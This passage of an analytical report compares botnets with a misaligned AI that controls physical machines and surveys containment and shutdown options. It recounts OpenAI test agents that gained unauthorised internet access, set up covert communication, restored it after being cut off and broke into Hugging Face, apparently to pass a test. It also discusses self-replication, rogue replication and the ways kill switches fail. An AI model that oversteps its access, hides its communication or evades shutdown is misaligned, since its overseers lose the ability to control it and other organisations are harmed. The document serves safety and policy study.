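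OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents had compromised Hugging Face. Its technical report dates the compromise to 11–13 July and its detection of suspicious activity to 19 July. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an attack by AI agents on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company that day without realising that the agents were its own, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

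There had been earlier signs. Agents left each other messages during training in mid-May, and later that month an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but the staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

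On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system the agents had been using, which erased their messages and cut off their communications. Tests resumed on the 7th, and by the next day new agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI notes that the research model had been trained while the earlier message board existed, so the model may have kept the habit of looking for one. Aisuru's operators took up to four weeks to resume attacks after the March seizure. The agents recovered much faster, though they were rebuilding something far simpler than a botnet.

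The incident supports a shorter *C* than the botnet record does, but only for targets with security staff. Hugging Face, which has such staff, shut the agents out within about two days, whereas the owner of an infected camera usually never learns of the infection. OpenAI, which had the power to stop everything, took eight days to do so from the start of the intrusion, or about ten weeks from the first messages in May.

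The incident provides no direct evidence about *a* or *h*, because OpenAI lists servers, credentials, data and code as compromised at Hugging Face, but no physical machinery.

The investigation also has limitations. The three investigators had to use AI agents to read most of the material, and these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though the investigators say they noted in the text any removal that was important to their conclusions.

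The behaviour may be rare in ordinary products. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and according to CyberScoop, it found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings used for ChatGPT. This is more reassuring about chatbots than about a misaligned AI, which could well appear first in a developer's internal tests.

### What people have done with AI tools

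Human attackers who use AI provide a larger sample. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the tools had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

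So the ceiling had not visibly changed. Attackers were reaching more of the machines that were already vulnerable, such as those with a forgotten access key that nobody had found. If that is the main effect of AI, past botnets are a poor guide to *N* even where *K* has stayed the same, because their operators may have lacked the time to find most of the vulnerable machines.

The same tools might shorten *C*. The NCSC found that they make a lot of noise on a network, so they are easy to detect, but warned that later tools might be stealthier.

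These findings could become outdated quickly. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), published on 22 September, reported that the number of attacks had not yet risen noticeably. In early November officials still saw no rise in attacks to match the number of weaknesses that software makers were fixing. Three weeks later the NCSC said the rise had begun in September, so even a national agency's information can be weeks out of date. The agency went further in December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

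The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, describes largely automated campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. The FBI named no victims or culprits. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, not AI that outperforms people at everything. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order directs the agency to use the term.

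The term "critical infrastructure" can also mislead here. The FBI uses it to include government and law enforcement, and the activity it describes is account break-ins and data theft. An attack on a water company's email counts as an attack on a critical infrastructure sector, even though it doesn't give the attacker control of any valves. The NCSC expects more serious attacks, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

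### Lack of interest or lack of ability

Botnet operators have mostly left physical machines alone. If the only reason was that there was no money in it, an AI with other aims might do far more harm than the record suggests. The record is a better guide if controlling the machines was too difficult.

Anyone who rents out connections needs to go unnoticed, but there is also good evidence that attackers lacked interest in physical machines. Supermarket refrigerator controllers were already exposed, but no one bothered to attack them until attackers with a political motive did, and they seem to have needed only weeks to prepare.

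Difficulty must also be part of the explanation. Some governments have had the motive and the skill for more than a decade, yet most of their attacks affected one site or a few dozen. Criminals had some motive too. Some customers of the botnets disrupted in March 2026 demanded money from the targets of their traffic floods, and someone able to stop thousands of freezers could have made similar demands. No botnet operator is known to have done so on a large scale, though fear of the police may also have deterred them.

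Lack of interest probably explains why mass attacks on actuators did not happen earlier, and the low ceiling explains why the attacks that did happen stopped at hundreds of stores. For an AI that wants physical effects, an estimator should therefore not reduce *h* because criminals left such machines alone. But *N* × *a* should still come from a count of exposed controllers. To reach 100,000 machines, an operator would need nearly 40 products with as many exposed controllers as Danfoss's 2,700, unless it gained control of a manufacturer's servers. Most criminal groups could not work on 40 products at once, but several hundred cooperating agents might be able to, and this is the most plausible way for an AI to exceed the historical record.

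According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors. That judgement concerns people who use AI, but a misaligned AI would have its own goals, and there is little evidence about what those would be.

The limited evidence suggests that an AI's aims would come from its training. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a discussion of METR's research on AI systems inside AI companies, argues that training rewards models for solving problems aggressively, or at least for convincing people that they have solved them. This might lead an AI to want more computing power. OpenAI's agents in July fit this description and had no use for a heater or a motor.

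Models have tried to copy their own weights in some experiments, usually after researchers set up a situation likely to provoke it. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

An AI that wanted control of physical machines would still have reasons to leave them alone for a while. Visible damage makes owners disconnect their equipment, as French supermarkets did within days. Blacking out a region could also shut down the computers the AI runs on. Until it no longer needed to hide, the AI might therefore behave like a criminal who rents out a botnet's connections, so quiet behaviour would be weak evidence that a botnet's operator was human or harmless.

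### The rogue replication threat model

In 2024 METR described a scenario called "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire money and computers, copy themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. Models of the time could not complete all the steps. The models in the 2026 experiments could break into computers and copy themselves, at least against easy targets, but the experiments did not test whether they could support themselves or survive a determined search.

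AI companies gave the scenario less weight over the same period. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. The company downgraded autonomous replication in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category for further research, so it no longer holds up the release of a model.

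Researchers disagree about how much the scenario matters. Sceptics argue that a growing population of rogue copies would become easier to find, since it would need ever more hardware and money. Governments could make it harder to buy or rent GPUs anonymously. The copies would also struggle to compete with legitimate companies, which would have far more computing power. A misaligned AI might do better to stay inside the company that built it, where it already has access to powerful systems. The events of July partly fit that last argument, because the agents' models kept running on OpenAI's own computers, although the agents also used outside services to stage the attack.

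Those who worry more about the scenario reply that nobody tracks most of the world's GPUs, and that some countries would not cooperate in a search. If the copies split into groups that chose different hiding places, finding one group would not reveal the others. Police and armies have rarely eliminated every member of a hacker network or an insurgency.

Both sides could be right, because a population can be very hard to eliminate and still be too small to compete with an AI company. But a small population could still run a large botnet. Prosecutors say that YunHe Wang managed millions of infected computers through about 150 servers, and simple devices such as cameras need very little supervision once infected. Restricting a rogue AI's access to GPUs therefore limits how well it can plan and how many attacks it can tailor, but doesn't limit how many cameras it can command.

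## Containing an AI that controls machines

A misaligned AI that had taken over physical machines would depend on both those machines and the computers running its model. Botnet defenders have long experience with hijacked devices but almost none with an operator that is itself software, so their methods should work better against the machines than against the AI.

### Botnet levers and the conditions behind them

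Defenders can seize a botnet's control channel when the infected devices get their orders from outside and a registry, hosting company or carrier is able and willing to close that route. An AI's hijacked machines would also need outside orders, since a refrigeration controller can't run a large model. As with botnets, whether anyone would close the route depends on which companies and countries it passes through. Closing it would do less against the computers that run the model, which could keep working independently, and it wouldn't cancel commands the machines had already received.

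Arresting a botnet's operator works when nobody else can run the botnet. Police can't arrest an AI, and if it runs as many identical copies, losing one does it little harm. Legal action might still help, because courts have power over anyone who released the AI, rented computers for it or refused to turn it off.

Defenders have also targeted the business side of botnets. Police have pursued people who buy attacks, and companies such as PayPal helped with the March 2026 operation. Those methods require an operator who sells something. OpenAI's agents in July had no customers and didn't need any, because OpenAI was paying for their computers. An AI that had to rent computers would need money and an account with a cloud company, so defenders would approach its suppliers, such as the cloud company, which could close the account.

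Repair by a manufacturer or internet provider is the botnet defense that carries over best to a misaligned AI, because it works the same way whoever hijacked the device. Deutsche Telekom's router patch would have protected its customers equally well from an AI that used the same weakness. But the manufacturer must still support the product and control its own update servers. Many of the refrigeration units that attackers hijacked in autumn 2026 were too old for any patch. Defenders would also have to repeat the repair more often against an AI that kept finding new weaknesses.

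### Shutting down the operator

If an AI controls the machines, defenders can shut down the operator itself by withdrawing its model or its computing power, an option they never had against the criminals who ran botnets.

Fortune (2026) described a very small case in which an agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works on the behaviour of AI agents at Meta, started mass-deleting her email. Telling it to stop had no effect, but cutting it off worked, presumably because it was not running anywhere else. Larger systems run on many computers at once, so they cannot be shut off at a single point, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). AI companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use.

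*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, arranges the possible responses as a ladder. It lists reasons each step might fail, which the table restates as conditions for success.

| Step | Who acts | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | developer, or the company using the model | somebody is watching closely and can see what the AI is doing |
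| Voluntary disconnection, cancelling passwords | developer or cloud provider | they know about every account the AI uses |
| Shutting down the model | developer | no copy runs on anyone else's computers |
| Shutting down the building | data centre operator | the operator is willing and reachable |
| Compulsory disconnection from the internet | carriers and other network companies | every one of them complies, and the law allows the order |
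| Cutting the electricity | power company, grid operator or government | the building has no backup power and is in the country |

The third step would have worked in July 2026, when all the agents' reasoning ran on OpenAI's own computers. It would not work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Colgan and colleagues also point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A rogue AI could therefore run at sites that are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it.

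Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally cut off an AI's electricity quickly. If private companies refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. Cutting grid power also might not be decisive, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power.

According to the paper, officials would most want this authority for a moderately dangerous system that runs on known hardware and that its developer can't stop. In a much worse emergency, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. The paper covers only American law and assumes the AI could not quickly restart elsewhere. If the AI could, cutting power to the hardware would probably fail.

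Shutting down the model completely would still leave the hijacked machines infected. A rival took over the devices that Rapper Bot left behind, and the same could happen to these machines. Shutting down the AI can end *C*, the time until control stops, but does not affect *R*, the time until the machines are clean.

### Manual operation, disconnection and local limits

Owners can deal with their own machines without finding the AI, proving who is responsible or getting a court order. In most of the physical attacks where recovery was quick, people at the site switched to manual control, restored a program from a backup or disconnected the equipment.

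Manual operation requires equipment that still has manual controls and staff who know how to use them. Ukraine's power companies had both in 2015 and restored electricity within about six hours. An attack on many sites at once might require weeks of manual work, and the known cases were too short to show whether utilities could sustain it. Keeping enough trained people is also expensive. The substations at the Polish wind and solar farms usually have no staff, so workers would have to drive there before they could operate the equipment manually.

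Disconnecting a machine from the network stops new commands immediately, but the owner loses remote monitoring and control. That matters little for a freezer in a staffed shop but more for a distant pumping station. Operators also have to disconnect the machine before it does harm. Frozen food takes hours to thaw, whereas a power grid reacts to a jump in demand within seconds.

For harm that fast, the most useful protection is a limit built into the machine or installed beside it, such as the random delay in British vehicle chargers or the conflict monitor at traffic lights. Such a limit works even if nobody notices the attack, but it has to be separate from whatever the intruder controls.

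Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests a similar separation for power stations. People would keep a physical shutdown mechanism for all large-scale generation, and it could not be bypassed over a network. Restarting would require two people to confirm their identities physically.

In the estimate, local limits reduce *h*, the fraction of actuator-equipped machines on which a command does harm. Disconnection reduces the number of machines the AI can command. Manual operation mostly reduces how long the harm lasts.

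### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Smith and colleagues ran their exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different participants each time. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of them senior enough to count as "principals". The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while the third had only one.

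In each two-hour session, participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening in other countries, and nobody knew who was responsible.

The second part took place a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled. The agents had spread through systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

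In all four sessions, participants doubted that the government could shut down cyber-physical systems on a large scale. They wanted to turn off only the riskiest machines but did not know which those were, or whether a selective shutdown was possible. They also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug but had none, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

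Participants thought any selective shutdown would need help from the companies that make, sell and operate the machines, some of them outside the United States. They also said the country had no plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems.

Not knowing who was responsible made decisions harder. Participants wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had launched the attack, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if a rogue AI had done it. Doing both would be very difficult, so they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

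This problem has also occurred in real attacks, where OpenAI and the staff of the smaller Polish heat plant both failed at first to recognise who was responsible.

Participants in one session pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and internet networks they needed to coordinate a response. In two sessions, participants discussed the public's role but did not reach agreement. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

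The exercises are good evidence of what experienced people think the government lacks, but weaker evidence that a response would fail. Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, but in the scenario the agents had already spread around the world before participants were asked for advice. The doubts about selective shutdown don't depend on that part of the scenario, because participants raised them in the first part, before they knew that an AI was responsible. A year later, Colgan and colleagues examined the law and reached a similar conclusion about electricity.

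### Extreme options

Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the exercise report, also studied what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread worldwide and threatened humanity or the survival of the government. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialised AI.

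A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer estimates that the pulse from one explosion would exceed 75 percent of its maximum strength over about 100,000 square kilometres. It would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

Nobody can be sure how much damage the pulses would do to their targets. Ordinary buildings weaken them, and a windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field inside about tenfold. The pulses could also badly damage the power grid, which might hurt people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and respond with nuclear weapons. Vermeer thinks cutting a data centre's power would probably be better if authorities know which one they want to stop.

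An internet shutdown could slow an AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. Vermeer examines three ways the United States could attempt one, including getting the largest network companies to stop routing traffic and shutting down the servers at the top of the domain name system. Many of the network companies are abroad. Shutting down the servers might be easier to arrange, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. However, domain names exist mainly for people's convenience, so losing them might not hinder an AI much.

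The remaining option is to disconnect the physical links. There are more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect them all quickly enough to be useful.

Even a partial shutdown would disrupt banking, public safety and industrial control systems. It would also leave the AI on the computers it already occupied. People would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

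Specialised AI might do less collateral damage. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would compete with the rogue AI for computing power. Another would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Its operators could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have only scattered stolen machines. Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other options, but calls it highly speculative. A program with enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

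Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. Containment may still be possible, though. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that requires long coordination with other countries. These measures most resemble what has worked against botnets.

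### Containment, neutralisation and recovery

Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, sets out a framework for responding after an AI has escaped control. It applies only when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It separates containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. Recovery means restoring what the incident and the response have damaged.

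Containing a misaligned AI roughly corresponds to taking down a botnet, and neutralising it to cleaning up the infected devices. But neutralising it also requires dealing with copies of the AI, which is the operator in this comparison.

Containment works on the things an AI needs in order to operate at a global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Gruetzemacher sorts the possible measures into three classes by severity:

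- Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre.
- Class 1 measures shut down groups of computers or parts of the network, or disable robots.
- Class 2 measures shut down power and other critical infrastructure over a wide area, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities use a class of measures once the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measures would cause. This rule could make them act too late if they count only the damage so far. When the number of hijacked machines is doubling every few hours, most of the damage may still be ahead. A better rule would compare the damage a measure would cause with the damage likely to follow without it.

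The framework also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI. For accidents, it recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. If an AI is resisting control, authorities should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. July's incident doesn't fit neatly into either category, because OpenAI's agents deliberately broke into another company, but apparently only to pass a test.

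Restoring systems too early could undo the containment. If copies of the AI remain, Gruetzemacher warns, the threat could return at nearly its earlier strength, and society would already have suffered the damage of one shutdown. But that damage grows the longer a shutdown lasts, so authorities would be under strong pressure to declare the threat over.

Something like this happened on a small scale in July, when OpenAI cut off one way its agents were communicating and new agents found another within two days.

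To reduce this risk, Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" until checks are complete. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage were already close to existential.

The framework's main gap is that it leaves out detection and verification, as the paper acknowledges. Authorities would need verification to know when they could safely restore a system. Botnet defenders can count the devices that still contact a sinkhole, and Çetin and colleagues waited 21 days before counting a customer as clean. Nobody has a comparable test for whether any copy of an AI is left.

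### Closing the gap in response times

Defenders have usually taken months to organise a botnet takedown, while the fastest-growing botnets spread in hours or days. Suppose a botnet starts with 10,000 devices and doubles every six hours, as Kimwolf may have done when it recovered. It has 160,000 devices after one day and reaches its full size of about 2 million after two. Defenders who act within the first day face at most 8 percent of that number. After the second day the botnet stops growing, so it is the same size whether they take a week or a year.

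Cutting *C* from a year to a week would still greatly shorten the time an AI controlled the machines. To reduce *N*, however, defenders would have to act while the botnet was growing. Only automatic measures could act quickly enough against the fastest worms.

The attacks on physical machines left defenders more time, because attackers usually had access for weeks or months before doing any damage. Defenders mostly failed to use that time because they did not notice the intrusion or did not understand it.

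*C* includes the time to notice an attack, decide what to do and do it. One carrier cut off McColo in about an hour, but a journalist had first spent four months collecting the evidence. Congressman Ted Lieu wrote in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. OpenAI took about ten weeks to stop them if we count from the agents' first messages in May. In both cases, most of the delay came before anyone decided to act.

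Better warning could shorten that delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes adapting intelligence agencies' method of watching for agreed signs of a developing threat. This would require analysts and access to company data, and would produce some false alarms.

Governments could also settle some decisions in advance. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends more wargames, more AI expertise in government and stronger critical infrastructure. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), emphasises coordination among responding organisations. Exercises are cheap compared with rebuilding infrastructure, but they help only if the people who took part are still in their jobs when an incident occurs,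 or have written down what they learned.

To carry out a decision to stop an AI quickly, officials would need a list of exposed controllers, a contact at each manufacturer who can act at night, and legal authority that courts have already accepted. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should make that decision and neglecting how anyone would carry it out. The list of controllers would also be useful to an attacker, so whoever kept it would have to protect it.

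The most expensive preparation is providing the backup systems, spare parts, and reserves of food and medicine that people would need to survive a shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew people could live through it. Such reserves would also help in other disasters, which makes the cost easier to justify.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligent AI would have to obey the limits of physics and computation, so engineers could base safeguards on those limits. This principle is reasonable for new equipment but offers less protection in the near term, because owners keep industrial machines for decades and many have not installed available patches.

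### Objections to built-in shutdown switches

Most "kill switch" proposals concern the AI model. Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

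Other governments have considered similar powers. California was preparing emergency-stop rules, according to *Самые мощные ИИ получат обязательный «рубильник». Калифорния готовит правила экстренной остановки* (Antipov, 2026). Britain was considering a last-resort power to switch off an entire data centre, according to *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр* (Antipov, 2026).

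Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would trigger such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. A hospital that relied on the model would have to keep a way of working without it, much as a power company has to keep its manual controls.

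A switch inside each car, robot or freezer raises different problems. Participants in two of the RAND exercises worried about security and civil rights. A government that could remotely stop every car of a certain model could also stop a particular person's car. And anyone who gained control of a fleet-wide switch could reach the whole fleet, which is already the main worry about manufacturers' servers.

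Some participants thought the switches would have to be physically built into the machines. If a person has to press the switch on the spot, nobody can misuse it from another country, but shutting down a large fleet takes many people. Assuming, for illustration, ten minutes per machine, shutting down a million machines would take about 4,200 people a 40-hour week. It would be much faster for owners to turn off their own machines, but the warning would have to reach them and they would have to believe it.

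Gruetzemacher proposes a stricter arrangement in which autonomous robots would stop working unless they regularly received permission from a system under human control. The robots' hardware would enforce this, so that software could not override it. But if the permission system failed, robots that were working properly would stop too. That might be acceptable in a warehouse, but a robot carrying a patient or holding up a heavy load would need a safe way to finish first.
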